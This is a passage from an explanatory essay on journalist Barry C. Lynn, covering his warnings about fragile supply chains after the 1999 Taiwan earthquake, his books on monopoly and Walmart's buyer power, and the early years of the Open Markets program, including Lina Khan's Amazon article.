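# Barry Lynn: from business journalist to founder of the Open Markets Institute

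## Who is Barry Lynn, and how did a business editor come to study monopoly?

Barry C. Lynn is an American journalist and author who has argued for more than twenty years that the United States lets private companies grow too powerful. He is executive director of the Open Markets Institute, an independent research and advocacy organisation in Washington that he founded in 2017. His three books are *End of the Line* (2005), *Cornered* (2010) and *Liberty from All Masters* (2020). Some web pages confuse him with Barry W. Lynn, who campaigned for the separation of church and state.

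Most of Lynn's work concerns antitrust law, which restricts monopolies, mergers and agreements between competitors and is usually called competition law outside the United States. Lawyers and economists dominate the field, and Lynn is neither. According to his Open Markets Institute staff profile, *Barry C. Lynn*, he has a BA in English from Columbia University, reported from South America for the Associated Press and Agence France-Presse, and was then executive editor of the magazine *Global Business*. A 1999 earthquake in Taiwan is central to the story of how he came to study monopoly. That story comes mostly from Lynn himself, and some parts of it are better supported than others.

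### Reporter and editor

The fullest account of Lynn's early life is a magazine profile by Mullins (2019), *Big Tech Is About to Spend a Ton of Money to Fight These People*, which draws largely on interviews with Lynn and people close to him. He grew up in a working-class part of Miami. He traces his sympathy for small independent businesses to his father, who lost an insurance job he hated and went into roofing with a neighbour. Lynn remembered that the economy of the time had room for a man to do that.

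Lynn entered Columbia in 1979 with financial aid, travelled in India for half a year after graduating, and moved to Latin America with his wife a few years later. In Caracas he worked for less than six months at the *Daily Journal*, an English-language newspaper. He and several colleagues wrote to the managers with ideas for improving the paper's journalism. The managers took the letter as the start of a union drive and fired Lynn, the most junior person on the staff. He found other work but kept helping his former colleagues, who eventually won formal union protection. Lynn told Mullins that the episode taught him how people without power can create some. He may have drawn that lesson only in hindsight, but it fits the way he later worked.

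His agency reporting took him to Peru, Venezuela and the Caribbean. He then moved to the magazine *Global Business*, though it is unclear when he became its editor. Mullins writes that Lynn and his wife moved to Washington in 1992 and that he became the magazine's editor there, but this may not mean that both happened in the same year. Penguin Random House's *Barry C. Lynn* and New America's profile of the same title both say he was executive editor for seven years. If he went straight from the magazine to New America, the Washington think tank he joined in 2001, those seven years began in about 1994. He may have held a lesser post at first, or Mullins may have run two events together. In any case, he was running the magazine in the second half of the 1990s, and nearly every source calls him its "executive editor".

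*Global Business* was a glossy monthly for managers of multinational companies, the people who decided where to put a factory and whom to buy parts from, in a decade when dozens of countries had just opened to foreign investment. The best evidence of what Lynn learned there is *Unmade in America*, an essay he published in *Harper's Magazine* in June 2002, soon after leaving. He complained that the public argument about globalisation had been about McDonald's and American culture, while hardly anyone had looked at what was happening to manufacturing. Companies that once made nearly everything in-house were handing the work to outside suppliers. Ericsson sold all its mobile-phone manufacturing to a Singapore-based contractor in January 2001. Cisco, for a time the most valuable company in the world, relied on other firms to design its chips, build its circuit boards and deliver the finished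 goods.

In just-in-time production, parts reach a factory shortly before workers fit them, so the company ties up little money in stock. In the late 1990s, Lynn wrote, computer makers commonly held 60 or even 120 days of inventory. By 2001, when Dell overtook Compaq as the largest maker of personal computers, Dell had cut its inventory to four days, while some 4,500 parts from hundreds of suppliers had to reach its plant in Austin, Texas.

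Single sourcing means relying on one supplier, or one place, for a part, so that a local failure can stop production elsewhere. A company may do this deliberately, because a larger order gets a better price. Lynn worried more about single sourcing that nobody had planned. Suppose Ford closes its fuel injector lines in Michigan and Germany and moves production to one plant in Brazil. If General Motors and DaimlerChrysler then hire the same Brazilian manufacturer, perhaps without knowing that Ford uses it, three competitors depend on one factory without any merger between them. Lynn called this "back-door consolidation" and thought it had already happened in electronics. In 2001, by his figures, Taiwan made nearly 90 percent of the world's scanners and most of its motherboards, the main circuit boards of computers.

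A company can safely keep little stock or rely on a single supplier, but not both. With 60 days of stock, it can sit out a two-week stoppage at its only supplier. With four days of stock, it can manage if a second supplier is ready, but otherwise it will run out before the stoppage ends.

### The earthquake of 21 September 1999

At 1:47 a.m. a magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck Chi-Chi, in central Taiwan, killing about 2,500 people. Most of the island's chip plants stood in a science park at Hsinchu, 110 kilometres north of the epicentre. Many were foundries, plants that make chips to other companies' designs. Most of the buildings survived. TSMC (1999), the island's best-known foundry company, announced the same morning that its structures and its water and power systems had survived, but that the park did not have normal electricity. CNNfn's *Chip shortage more likely* (1999) reported that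 all 28 foundries there were still without power the next day.

The loss of power did more harm than the shaking. A chip plant that stops without warning loses much of the work on its lines, and engineers have to recalibrate and safety-check the machines before restarting them. Merrill Lynch analysts expected the plants to lose one and a half to two weeks of production in all, according to Computerworld's *Taiwan quake endangers chip supply*. Semiconductor Digest reported that TSMC was getting a quarter of its usual electricity three days after the quake and that full power returned on day five. Its output of wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made, was at 20 percent on day five and 90 percent on day eight.

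Observers disagreed about the rest of the industry. On 7 October, Moore (1999) reported two estimates in *Chip woes worse?*. The head of the American chip makers' association said the big foundries were at 75 percent of capacity or better, while a research analyst put Taiwan as a whole at about 50 percent. The optimists seem to have been closer. Some weeks after the quake, a Tech Monitor trade report cited a Goldman Sachs analyst who said that most plants were running again within four days and at full production within ten. The analyst had been amazed, on a trip to the United States, to find a front-page story predicting a six-month recovery.

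Taiwan's share of the world's chip supply was far smaller than press reports suggested. CNNfn put it at two-thirds and the *Taipei Times* at more than half. Berger and Tomy (2025), in *Supply Chain Shocks and Firm Productivity*, put Taiwan's share of world wafer capacity at 17 percent (Asia had 60 percent of the total, and Taiwan had 29 percent of Asia's). Merrill Lynch estimated its share by value at only about 10 percent. The reporters may have confused chips with other computer parts, such as motherboards, monitors and batteries, for which Berger and Tomy give Taiwan a two-thirds share. The lower figure is more interesting for Lynn's purposes, because it means that losing about a sixth of the world's wafer production for a week or two was enough to affect companies across the Pacific within days.

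They felt it mostly as a rise in prices. The spot price of memory chips, the price for immediate delivery, rose fivefold, and contract prices for large customers rose 25 percent. Compaq told retailers that it could not fill all its Christmas orders. Hewlett-Packard expected sales growth at the bottom of its forecast because of late shipments. Moore (1999) reported in *Dell 3Q to feel pinch* that Advanced Micro Devices was short 150,000 motherboards for its new processor. Dell warned on 18 October that memory prices would hurt its profits, and they did. Its operating margin fell to 9.6 percent, from 11.3 percent a year before. But Phillips, who covered the results for the trade press, also reported that Dell's revenue rose 41 percent in the same quarter.

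Berger and Tomy, two accounting researchers at the University of Chicago, come closest to an independent measurement. They searched company filings for American high-technology manufacturers with suppliers in Taiwan and found 103. On the day of the earthquake, these firms' shares fell by 4.6 percent on average, against 1.4 percent for comparable firms that bought elsewhere. Most of the firms that disclosed their terms bought through single purchase orders rather than long-term contracts, which left them exposed when prices jumped. In the following years, the affected firms restructured more often than their peers and cut investment and research spending, and their productivity rose by 10 to 11 percent relative to them. The productivity gain is some evidence against lasting damage, though a firm can become more productive without becoming safer from the next earthquake.

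Another study, *Financial performance of supply chains after disruptions*, followed the share prices of four large computer makers after the quake. It found that once component prices had jumped, investors expected lower profits from companies with "pull-type" supply chains, which build to order and so hold little inventory. That is close to Lynn's point about just-in-time production, which people in the industry had also seen. A December 31 report in the Taipei Times (1999) on computer preparations for the year 2000 named just-in-time delivery and single sourcing as the practices that left high-tech companies open to disruption.

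### How the story grew

The *Harper's* essay is Lynn's earliest account that can be compared with these figures, and it is fairly restrained. Lynn wrote that most of Taiwan's suppliers were back within a week and that worldwide electronics orders fell 7 percent in October. He was alarmed because he thought a slightly stronger quake, or one a few miles closer to Hsinchu, could have paralysed large parts of the world economy for months.

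Later versions are more dramatic. Penguin's description of his first book, *End of the Line* (2006), says factories in California and Texas began to close within days, with Dell and Hewlett-Packard shutting assembly lines and sending workers home. Mullins also writes that computer plants in both states shut down. Moore's two reports, Phillips's account of Dell's results and the Tech Monitor article mention no shutdowns. They describe higher prices, late shipments and unfilled orders, and a Dell spokesman told Moore in mid-October that availability was not an issue. Some lines may well have stopped for a few days without a reporter noticing, but the claim that factories closed needs better evidence. The 2002 version, which describes a near miss, is more reliable.

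Lynn also claimed that Dell's executives had known almost nothing of their dependence on TSMC, because Dell's suppliers, not Dell, bought the chips. Investors seem to have had at least a rough idea of who depended on Taiwan, since they marked down the right companies' shares on the first day. But Berger and Tomy found that some firms disclosed their Taiwanese suppliers only when they had to explain the earthquake to shareholders. So Lynn was probably partly right, at least about companies two or three steps removed from the foundry.

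The shortage hurt some buyers more than others, which bears more directly on monopoly than anything in his essay. On 7 October Michael Dell told analysts that his company would use its leverage over suppliers to get parts. "We're going to squeeze out the little guys," he said, according to the Taipei Times (1999). Dell turned out to be wrong about his company's margins, but the main losers, according to Tech Monitor, were indeed small shops across Asia that assembled unbranded computers and had to buy parts at spot prices. Their computers had been cheaper than the famous brands, but suddenly cost as much or more. Some of the stallholders went out of business.

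### From supply chains to antitrust law

Lynn says the earthquake made him ask, "How is it that things became so concentrated?" His first answer, in the 2002 essay, was about national security. It had little to do with monopoly and did not discuss antitrust law. Lynn had asked manufacturers how they would cope if the supply of a key component stopped. They usually said they could restart elsewhere within days, or within weeks if a much bigger earthquake hit Hsinchu. When he asked about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, one chief executive answered, "There are no models for that." Lynn concluded that American companies had given foreign governments, above all China's, a hold over the United States like the one oil exporters had in 1973.

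Lynn learned about antitrust law later, while researching his first two books. He told Mullins that he found an American antitrust tradition that had largely lapsed. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890 and created the Federal Trade Commission in 1914, after decades of anger at industrialists such as John D. Rockefeller. For much of the twentieth century, officials enforced these laws against even modest concentrations of power. In the 1960s, the government won a case against a merger of two Los Angeles grocery chains that together would have had 7.5 percent of the local market.

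Robert Bork did more than anyone to end this. Bork, a law professor who had served in the Nixon administration, argued in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) that the proper aim of antitrust law was economic efficiency, and that a merger or even a monopoly was a problem only if it harmed "consumer welfare". Judges and officials of both parties took up the idea, and since about 1980 this consumer welfare standard has dominated American antitrust. Courts applying it judge a merger or business practice by its effect on consumers, which in practice has mostly meant its effect on prices. The standard is attractive because prices can be measured, and a judge who asks about them has less room to punish a company merely for being large.

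Hsinchu would have raised no concern under that test, because memory chips had been getting cheaper for years. The usual measure of concentration, the Herfindahl index, would have raised no alarm either. It adds up the squares of firms' market shares and reaches 10,000 for a pure monopoly. Berger and Tomy report that it stood at about 137 for American high-technology manufacturing in 1997, below the average for manufacturing as a whole. By that standard the industry was fiercely competitive, but the index doesn't measure whether the firms all buy from the same industrial park.

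Much of the concentration Lynn described came from many separate decisions to buy from the cheapest good supplier, and there was often no merger for a court to block. A stricter antitrust law therefore might not have prevented the trouble. Blaming fragile supply chains on weak enforcement requires showing how one led to the other, and the earthquake alone doesn't show that.

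## What do "End of the Line" and "Cornered" argue, and how well have they held up?

Lynn's 2002 essay described a fragile industrial system but did not really explain why sensible managers had built one. In *End of the Line* (2005) he mostly blamed free trade and companies that answered only to their shareholders. In *Cornered* (2010) he instead blamed monopoly, and treated fragile supply chains as one of its many effects. His warning about supply chains has held up fairly well. He never quite showed that monopoly had made them fragile, though he was right about a good deal else, especially the power of very large buyers.

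### One plant, many customers

In *End of the Line*, Lynn argued that the pattern he had found in electronics was spreading through manufacturing, from cars to toys. Mark Levinson, a trade union economist, explained in a review for *The American Prospect* that once one company buys a part from a cheap outside supplier, price pressure usually forces its rivals to do the same. The whole industry then comes to depend on a few suppliers, sometimes only one. Each decision makes sense to the manager who makes it. But just-in-time production leaves the companies with almost no stock, so if a fire or a war stops the supplier, they all soon have to stop production too.

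One of Lynn's cases was an accident that few people outside the chip industry had noticed. According to *Book Launch -- End of the Line* (2005), the Wilson Center's summary of a talk he gave that October, an explosion in July 1993 at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan, destroyed half the world's capacity to make a special epoxy resin that chip makers needed for semiconductor cases. The price of memory chips doubled, and personal computers cost $100 more. It's a good example because nobody would have thought of resin as a strategic product. But the main result seems to have been a jump in prices rather than a collapse, as after the Taiwan earthquake of 1999.

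Lynn pointed out that governments already protect other complex systems by making banks hold capital against losses and keeping petroleum reserves that they can share in an emergency. He wanted similar safeguards for manufacturing. He proposed that no more than 25 percent of a key product come from any one country, that companies have two or three suppliers for each component, and that managers publish how far they depended on particular sources. He also wanted stricter antitrust enforcement. According to Levinson's account, the book also called for limiting any global firm to 25 percent of an American market and protecting workers' right to organise.

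Paul Magnusson of *BusinessWeek*, who commented on the talk, expected stiff opposition to the antitrust and double-sourcing proposals. He compared them to the "Buy American" rules for defence purchases, which had caused trouble in Iraq when American suppliers could not meet a surge in demand for body armour. Audience members asked whether insurers could cover the risk instead, but insurance would only compensate a company for lost sales, not produce any parts. Disclosure looks like the best of Lynn's proposals, since it costs little and some companies had revealed their Taiwanese suppliers only after the earthquake.

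The reviews were mostly good. Publishers Weekly said some readers might find Lynn "excessively alarmist" but welcomed the book, and the *Washington Post* called it "Tom Friedman for grown ups", according to quotations Penguin chose for its website. (Friedman's *The World Is Flat* was that year's popular case for globalisation.) In Salon's *Our house of cards* (2005), the reviewer thought the book should be required reading but complained, as Levinson did, that Lynn put far too much of the blame on Bill Clinton. The complaint is fair, because American manufacturers had been moving abroad long before Clinton took office and both parties supported free trade.

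Vinik (2017), in *Inside the new battle against Google*, writes that Lynn also briefed senior officials at the Treasury, the CIA and the Defense Department. But policymakers in Washington soon settled on a more comforting view, that interdependence makes war less likely because countries that rely on each other's factories have too much to lose by fighting. Lynn later told ProMarket that most of the powerful people he spoke to, apart from the economists, saw the problem at once but had no idea what to do about it and wanted him to leave the room.

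The reply about war doesn't refute Lynn, since interdependence could make war less likely but far more damaging if it came. It also matters who depends on whom. Lynn feared that the United States might help hard-liners in Beijing put down an uprising just to protect its supply lines. The idea that trade more or less guarantees peace has looked weaker since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite its large gas trade with Europe.

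### Japan in 2011 and the shortages of 2020 to 2022

When an earthquake and tsunami struck northern Japan in March 2011, many economists expected little effect on growth elsewhere, because the region has less industry than the south. By June, as Lynn wrote in *Built to Break* within a year of the disaster, there was an unprecedented "supply paralysis". In *Operations' Intricate Science*, four researchers at Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business illustrate the same disruption with the car industry's microcontrollers, the small chips that run a vehicle's electronics. Fortune (2011) reported that the insurer Munich Re put the cost of the disaster at $210 billion for the first nine months of 2011. That figure gives Lynn's argument little support, because it estimates the direct damage and not the effects on factories on other continents.

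Lynn and Yossi Sheffi, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later concluded in an article that the global economy had "not yet experienced a systemic supply chain disruption", but that the recent disasters might be harbingers of one. So although Lynn had called the 1999 earthquake the first "modern industrial crash", he accepted that neither it nor the tsunami was the systemic disruption he had in mind.

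The pandemic came much closer. In 2005 Lynn had warned that flu, war in Korea or an uprising in India could devastate global production. Michael Osterholm, a leading epidemiologist, cited Lynn's work in his own talk at the Wilson Center and noted that the United States relied on just-in-time imports of respiratory masks. Fifteen years later American hospitals ran short of them. Lynn had forecast this kind of disruption well. In an earlier passage, which the journalist David Dayen quoted during the shortages, he warned that war, revolution, disease or natural disaster could cut the country off from "keystone industrial components".

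Ian Goldin, an Oxford scholar, also predicted that a pandemic would disrupt supply chains, as the *New York Times* reporter Peter Goodman recalled in 99% Invisible's *How the World Ran Out of Everything*. In *End of the Line*, Lynn worried most about a stoppage in one place that spreads outward, but the virus closed factories in many countries at once, while people stuck at home bought more goods than usual. A second supplier abroad is not much use if both countries are in lockdown. Larger stocks would have helped more, so Lynn's criticism of just-in-time production stands up well. Goodman, in an interview with the Institute for New Economic Thinking, also blamed just-in-time production and the pursuit of shareholder returns. But the "coming fall of the global corporation" in Lynn's subtitle did not happen.

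Paul Krugman wrote in his column *Of Shots and Supply-Chain Snarls* that Lynn "warned about supply-chain risks a long time ago". Lynn deserves that credit, but he and his colleagues have since claimed somewhat more. In *The Open Markets Primer on Economic Interdependence, Industrial Supply Chains, and Shocks*, his institute describes *End of the Line* as the most complete history of how monopolisation, outsourcing and offshoring together weakened industry. The book did deal with consolidation, but monopoly did not strike readers in 2005. Salon's reviewer, for one, never mentioned antitrust. Lynn (2021) later told a Senate subcommittee, in *The Lessons of America's Supply Chain Crisis*, that the shortages were part of "America's monopoly crisis".

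Lynn went further the following May, telling a House subcommittee in *America's BREAK and TAKE Economic System* (2022) that concentration had given corporations the power to drive up prices across the economy. The book had warned of shortages, so this is a different claim and needs its own evidence. Many American industries had been concentrated for decades while inflation stayed low, so concentration alone can't explain why prices rose sharply in 2021. It may explain why some companies could raise prices by more than their costs had risen once the shortages had begun.

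### Walmart and the power of a buyer

In *Breaking the Chain*, a long *Harper's* article of July 2006, Lynn traced outsourcing to the Reagan administration's retreat from antitrust enforcement. He thought most people were wrong to trace it to new technology and global markets. In the passages that appear in Salon's *Break up Wal-Mart* (2006), he reasons that when the government stopped blocking mergers, large manufacturers bought up their rivals. Once they controlled their markets, he argues, they no longer had to own factories or laboratories, which are expensive and risky. They could close them or spin them off and buy from smaller companies, which had to accept their terms because they had no other way to reach customers.

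This at least supplies the missing link, and it may be right for some of the companies he names, such as Boeing and Merck. It fits his earlier examples less well. Dell built its business on other companies' parts, rather than by buying its rivals and then selling off chip plants, and Ericsson was a Swedish company. Cheap transport and low foreign wages would have tempted such companies whatever the Justice Department did about mergers.

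The article is mainly about monopsony, the economists' term for a dominant buyer's power to dictate terms to its suppliers or workers. According to *The mirror of monopoly*, an extract from the article, Walmart made one in every five retail sales in the United States and more than 30 percent of the sales of many goods. A manufacturer that loses such a customer can't simply find another. Lynn feared that suppliers would earn too little to maintain "the machines and skills on which we all rely".

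A made-up example shows why a supplier might agree to a price that eventually ruins it. A pickle factory has fixed costs of $300,000 a year and spends another $5 on each of the 100,000 jars it makes. At $10 a jar, its profit is $200,000. Its biggest customer, which takes 30,000 jars, demands a $7 price. If the factory refuses and can't sell those jars elsewhere, its profit falls to $50,000. If it agrees, it still makes $110,000. So it agrees, and shoppers may get cheaper pickles. But the factory now has $90,000 less each year for new machines or better wages, and if every other customer wins the same discount, it will lose $100,000 a year.

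Something like this happened to a real pickle maker, Vlasic, which had spent decades persuading people to pay extra for its brand. *The Wal-Mart You Don't Know* (Fishman, 2003) describes how Walmart sold a gallon jar of Vlasic pickles for $2.97, less than most grocers charged for a quart. Shoppers bought so many jars that they distorted the company's business, from the farm field to its accounts.

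Suppliers can respond by making the product worse. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *The Case for Breaking Up Walmart* cites Fishman's later finding that Walmart could push even Philips into lowering the quality of its televisions, and adds that pressure on suppliers' margins takes money from their workers. Employers can also have this kind of power over workers directly. If only a few companies in an area hire people with a certain skill, those people have little bargaining power, even if goods in the shops are cheap. In a later *Harper's* essay, Lynn wrote about Silicon Valley, where engineers had once been free to move between companies because California refused to enforce non-compete agreements.

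A writer at National Review, the conservative magazine, called the article the most cogent case against the writer's own position, and quoted Lynn's view that antitrust had once served as "a sort of constitutional law" for the economy. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Unconvincing Antitrust Case Against Wal-Mart* dismissed the article as mostly "hand waving". Some of its evidence was shaky. Lynn emphasized that four of Walmart's top ten suppliers had gone bankrupt "in recent years", but a Salon reader traced the claim to a 2001 study of the top ten suppliers of 1994.

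A more serious difficulty is that buyer power does the most harm when suppliers are small and have many competitors, but many of Walmart's suppliers were giants such as Procter & Gamble, with plenty of power over prices themselves. When Walmart forces a company like that to lower its prices, some of the supplier's monopoly profit may go to shoppers, many of them poor, who would pay more if the government broke Walmart up. Lynn has to show that the damage to factories and workers outweighs this benefit, and his examples aren't enough to establish that.

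The consumer welfare standard makes it easy to weigh pressure on suppliers and competitors against lower prices. *Case Example*, an archived U.S. Department of Justice page, weighs a complaint that Walmart pressed suppliers to charge its competitors more, and threatened to stop buying if they refused, against savings from better inventory management and faster payment, which led to lower prices. The savings outweigh the complaint. Lynn would have counted the pressure on suppliers and competitors as a harm in itself.

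### The hidden monopolies of *Cornered*

*Cornered* grew out of the Walmart article, and Lynn was still writing it when the financial crisis began. The first chapter opens with a woman in Arizona whose two kittens died on the same day in 2007, shortly before Menu Foods recalled contaminated pet food sold under 150 brand names. Five of the top six independent brands had hired Menu Foods, as had 17 of the 20 largest food retailers that sold wet pet food under their own names, and the company packed expensive and cheap cans on the same lines.

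By Lynn's own estimate, though, Menu Foods made less than a quarter of American pet food by weight. Its share of wet food alone would have been higher, but its share of all pet food would have been within the market-share limit he had proposed five years earlier. The case supports his view that ordinary measures of concentration miss a great deal, but it also shows that his own limit might not have restricted the company.

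Lynn then turns to other products in the shop. Two companies sold more than 80 percent of the toothpaste, including brands that looked independent. In *How Much Do Monopolies Control?*, an extract from the book, he puts Procter & Gamble's share at over 75 percent for men's razors and about 60 percent for laundry detergent. Large retailers also name one supplier as "category captain" to plan the shelves for a whole class of products, including its competitors'. The reviewer for Front Porch Republic, a website devoted to localism, was struck by the eyewear company Luxottica. It owned or ran LensCrafters, Pearle Vision, Sunglass Hut and the optical counters of several department stores, so shoppers who compared prices among them were still dealing with one company.

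Lynn's best evidence that hidden concentration makes industry fragile comes from car makers. In late 2008 Alan Mulally, the head of Ford, asked Congress to lend money to Ford's rivals. He said that more than 90 percent of Ford's suppliers also served those rivals, and that if one of those rivals went bankrupt, Ford's own plants could stop within days or even hours. His testimony is much stronger evidence than the disputed stories of factory closures in 1999, and it shows that an industry with more than ten large competitors can still have a common point of failure. But it doesn't support breaking up car companies, because even ten more of them could all have bought from the same suppliers.

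### Has competition really declined?

Lynn admitted that he had kept numbers to a minimum in *Cornered*, partly because the government had stopped collecting good data on monopoly. The law professor Tim Wu nevertheless took the book as evidence of a general trend, relying on Lynn's finding that dominance by two or three firms was "increasingly the rule", according to Boing Boing's *American oligopolies are the new monopolies* (2013). Economists have since found some support for this. Vinik reported that by 2017 academic papers had documented growing concentration across industries and linked it to higher markups (the gap between a product's price and the cost of making one more unit), higher profits and lower investment. Thomas Philippon, a finance professor at New York University, argues in *The Great Reversal* that competition has declined in most of the American economy, though he warns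 that prices, profit rates and market shares are all imperfect measures of it.

The dispute is mostly about how to interpret these measures. A company may gain market share because it bought its rivals or because it served customers better, and the share alone doesn't show which. A software firm that spends heavily on development and almost nothing on each copy will have an enormous markup, but perhaps only an ordinary profit. National figures can also mislead. When a chain opens in a town that had one shop, national concentration goes up even though the town has more choice.

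Other figures in *Cornered* need the same care. Front Porch Republic repeats Lynn's statistic that self-employment fell from 18.5 percent of Americans at work in 1948 to 7.5 percent in 2003. Chain stores surely caused some of that decline, but many of the self-employed in 1948 were farmers, and mechanization was a major reason their numbers fell. It seems likely that concentration has risen in many industries and that weak enforcement contributed. The evidence doesn't support Lynn's stronger claim that a handful of people control nearly every activity in the country.

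### Markets as political constructions

Lynn's history of American policy runs from Thomas Jefferson and James Madison, who distrusted concentrated power of any kind, to the officials of both parties who pursued the grocery chain A&P with antitrust charges between 1917 and 1979. In 1981, he writes, "we stopped enforcing that law". This is too strong, since Reagan's Justice Department agreed to break up the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1982 and Clinton's sued Microsoft in 1998. But the change in doctrine was real, and Lynn does not blame it only on conservatives such as Robert Bork. He told ProMarket that left-wing economists, among them Lester Thurow and the followers of John Kenneth Galbraith, had welcomed the change. They expected large corporations to be efficient and assumed the government could regulate them, but in Lynn's view they forgot that someone else might take over the government.

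Lynn's history rests on a claim that every market runs on rules that somebody has to make. Front Porch Republic takes up the example of Jay Gould, a railway magnate who wanted to monopolise building materials in New York and forbade his railways to carry his competitors' goods. Builders got a free market only when the law obliged railways to carry everyone's freight, though on one view Gould was free to do as he liked with his own trains. Lynn argues that if the public doesn't set such rules, a dominant company will, and he calls that company a "private government". His later example was Amazon, which could decide which books and publishers did well.

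Lynn is right that markets can't exist without rules of property and contract. But economics can still help show which rules work better, and he overreaches in dismissing it. "When the technocrats tell you it's science, that's bunk," he told Vinik. A study of what happened to prices or wages after a merger may be good or bad, but the fact that the response to its findings is a political decision doesn't make it bunk.

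Thomas Frank reviewed *Cornered* for the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2010 and called it "a manifesto for our times", a phrase that New America's *Are Monopolies Destroying America?* quoted to advertise an event. Frank regretted that the antimonopoly tradition had become "a museum piece". Kwak (2010), in *Monopolies Everywhere*, drew the modest conclusion from the review that the laws already existed and the country needed officials and Supreme Court justices willing to use them. According to Mullins, the book also led lawyers to subpoena Lynn as a witness in an antitrust case involving a company he had criticised, and he had to pay his own lawyer out of savings.

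### The New Brandeis movement and its critics

These ideas became central to the New Brandeis movement, named after the judge Louis Brandeis, whose members want antitrust law to limit concentrated private power as well as high prices. Lina Khan, Lynn's first hire, later applied them to Amazon in a well-known law article. Lynn told Vinik that makers of cars, chemicals and metals could stay large and own their suppliers, provided they had real competitors. In farming, retail and services, he wanted the law to favour independent owners, so that a person with the means to open a restaurant or an insurance agency would not have to compete with a giant company.

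Herbert Hovenkamp, a leading antitrust scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, objects that this asks too much of antitrust law. He told Mullins that courts can judge whether a merger restricts competition, but that the law isn't designed to deal with corporate influence over Congress. Lynn answers that Americans wrote these laws to restrain private power, and that Bork later narrowed their purpose. Lynn's account of the history is reasonable. But even if the original purpose was political, a judge still needs to know how much political influence is too much, and rules on lobbying or campaign money would deal with the problem more directly.

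Diana Moss raises a different objection, which is awkward for Lynn because she has long wanted tougher enforcement and he thanked her in *Cornered*. As president of the American Antitrust Institute, she told Vinik that the consumer welfare standard "isn't just about price" and that officials should enforce it with more rigour and imagination. If she is right, a court could act against some of the abuses Lynn describes without abandoning the standard. Lynn doubts that it would. He told ProMarket that regulators' minds were captive to the idea of efficiency, so even honest ones dismissed problems before looking at them. Moss is probably right about what the standard permits, and Lynn about how officials had mostly used it.

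Joshua Wright, a conservative law professor, coined the label "hipster antitrust" on Twitter, and Senator Orrin Hatch repeated it on the Senate floor in July 2017. The label is a joke, but an aide to Senator Mike Lee made a similar point seriously, accusing the movement of shaping markets to fit "certain people's aesthetic preferences". Somebody would have to decide which industries should have small owners and how much more shoppers should pay as a result. Former antitrust officials, most of whom spoke to Vinik anonymously, asked how an agency could judge a merger on such grounds and predicted that the courts would laugh at the attempt.

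Lynn's colleague Matt Stoller replied that the government had policed monopolies perfectly well before Bork. Lynn said more bluntly that once politicians wanted a different policy, the technocrats would learn it or "go back to their farms". That doesn't help an official decide which merger to block, but Lynn was not much concerned with persuading antitrust lawyers. He said their goal was "to change the way policymakers see the world".

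## How did Open Markets grow inside New America, and why did it leave?

New America suited Lynn well for a long time. Ted Halstead had co-founded the think tank in 1999, two years before Lynn arrived, because he thought Washington's research institutes were partisan, bureaucratic and captured by their donors. Washingtonian (2018) reports that New America took on little-known writers as fellows and gave its program directors a lot of freedom. The directors raised their own money and paid a fraction of it to the think tank, so they could keep working on an unfashionable subject for as long as they could find a funder. Phil Longman, Lynn's longtime collaborator, said the founders wanted "a welcoming place for intellectual misfits".

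They also raised money in Silicon Valley, which had mostly kept away from Washington. Eric Schmidt, who then ran the software firm Novell and later ran Google, joined the board. He said at the time that New America's ideas "may well include some I might not agree with".

### A program run by journalists

Mullins dates the launch of Lynn's program to 2010 and Vinik to 2011. Both may be right, since Mullins adds that the name Open Markets came later.

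Lynn saw little point in publishing policy papers and hoping that journalists would mention them, as most think tanks do, when he and his colleagues could write the articles. "We can vertically integrate and do the writing ourselves," he told Vinik, borrowing the term for a company that takes over its own suppliers or distributors. Many of the articles appeared in the *Washington Monthly*, a left-leaning magazine. They dealt with airlines and poultry, and some blamed monopolies for the decline of black-owned businesses and the growing inequality between regions. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor who became a fellow of the program in 2014, recalls in The Intercept's *How I Got Fired From a D.C. Think Tank* that the team also investigated the seed company Monsanto and big companies' use of private arbitration instead of the courts.

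A magazine story can show harm that doesn't appear in price data, such as a farmer's fear of the only company that will buy his chickens, but not how common that harm is. Economists who already thought *Cornered* had too few numbers therefore had little reason to change their minds. But Lynn was trying to build a political following, and magazine stories worked well for that. Joe Maxwell, a former lieutenant governor of Missouri who ran a group campaigning for competition in farming, told Vinik that Lynn was "the central conduit" through which farmers with the same complaint found one another.

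Money was scarce and businesses wouldn't pay for this work, so Lynn relied on a few smaller foundations. He supported himself partly by writing for American Airlines' in-flight magazine, even though his team was criticising airline mergers. Leading members of Congress refused his calls. The team met with Martin O'Malley, a former governor of Maryland, and with the staff of Jim Webb, a former senator, but neither man would take up the issue. Lynn once interrupted a meeting between the Nobel Prize-winning economist Joseph Stiglitz and a student, promising to take a minute, and stayed for an hour, but according to Mullins, Stiglitz seemed unmoved.

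Things began to change in 2012, when Paul Krugman cited Lynn and Longman's work in a *New York Times* column about why wages stayed low while corporate profits hit records. *The Economist* later called for stronger antitrust enforcement in a cover story, President Obama's economic advisers published research on consolidation, and the Democrats put antitrust back into their platform in 2016. Mullins presents Krugman's column as the first of these events. How far Lynn's team caused the later ones is unclear, because economists were finding signs of rising concentration in their own data at about the same time.

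### Lina Khan and Amazon

Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, was the first person Lynn hired. She had recently left college and had no particular interest in antitrust. Lynn gave her a crash course, and she spent much of her time interviewing farmers about their dealings with big meatpackers such as Tyson and Perdue. She also wrote about airlines and the chocolate business. She then went to Yale Law School, where Robert Bork had once taught. In 2017 the Yale Law Journal published her article "Amazon's Antitrust Paradox", whose title plays on Bork's *The Antitrust Paradox*.

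Khan starts from the fact that Amazon usually lowers prices, which counts in its favour under the consumer welfare standard. But a company with enough money can keep its prices artificially low until smaller competitors close, and may then have the market to itself. Courts once readily treated this as illegal "predatory pricing". Since 1993, however, the Supreme Court has required anyone who sues over it to show that the company sold below cost and was likely to recover its losses later through higher prices. That is hard to show when a company sells millions of products, because it may lose money on one and recover it on another, or wait years to do so.

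The Supreme Court made these cases hard to win because competition is supposed to produce price cuts, and a judge who punishes them too readily will protect inefficient shops at the expense of their customers. Antitrust lawyers also told Vinik that online "competition is just a click away", since a new search engine or social network needs far less equipment than a new railway. That argument is weaker for Amazon, because a competitor would need warehouses and a delivery system as well as a website. Khan had found a real gap in the law, but it is hard to close without discouraging ordinary discounts.

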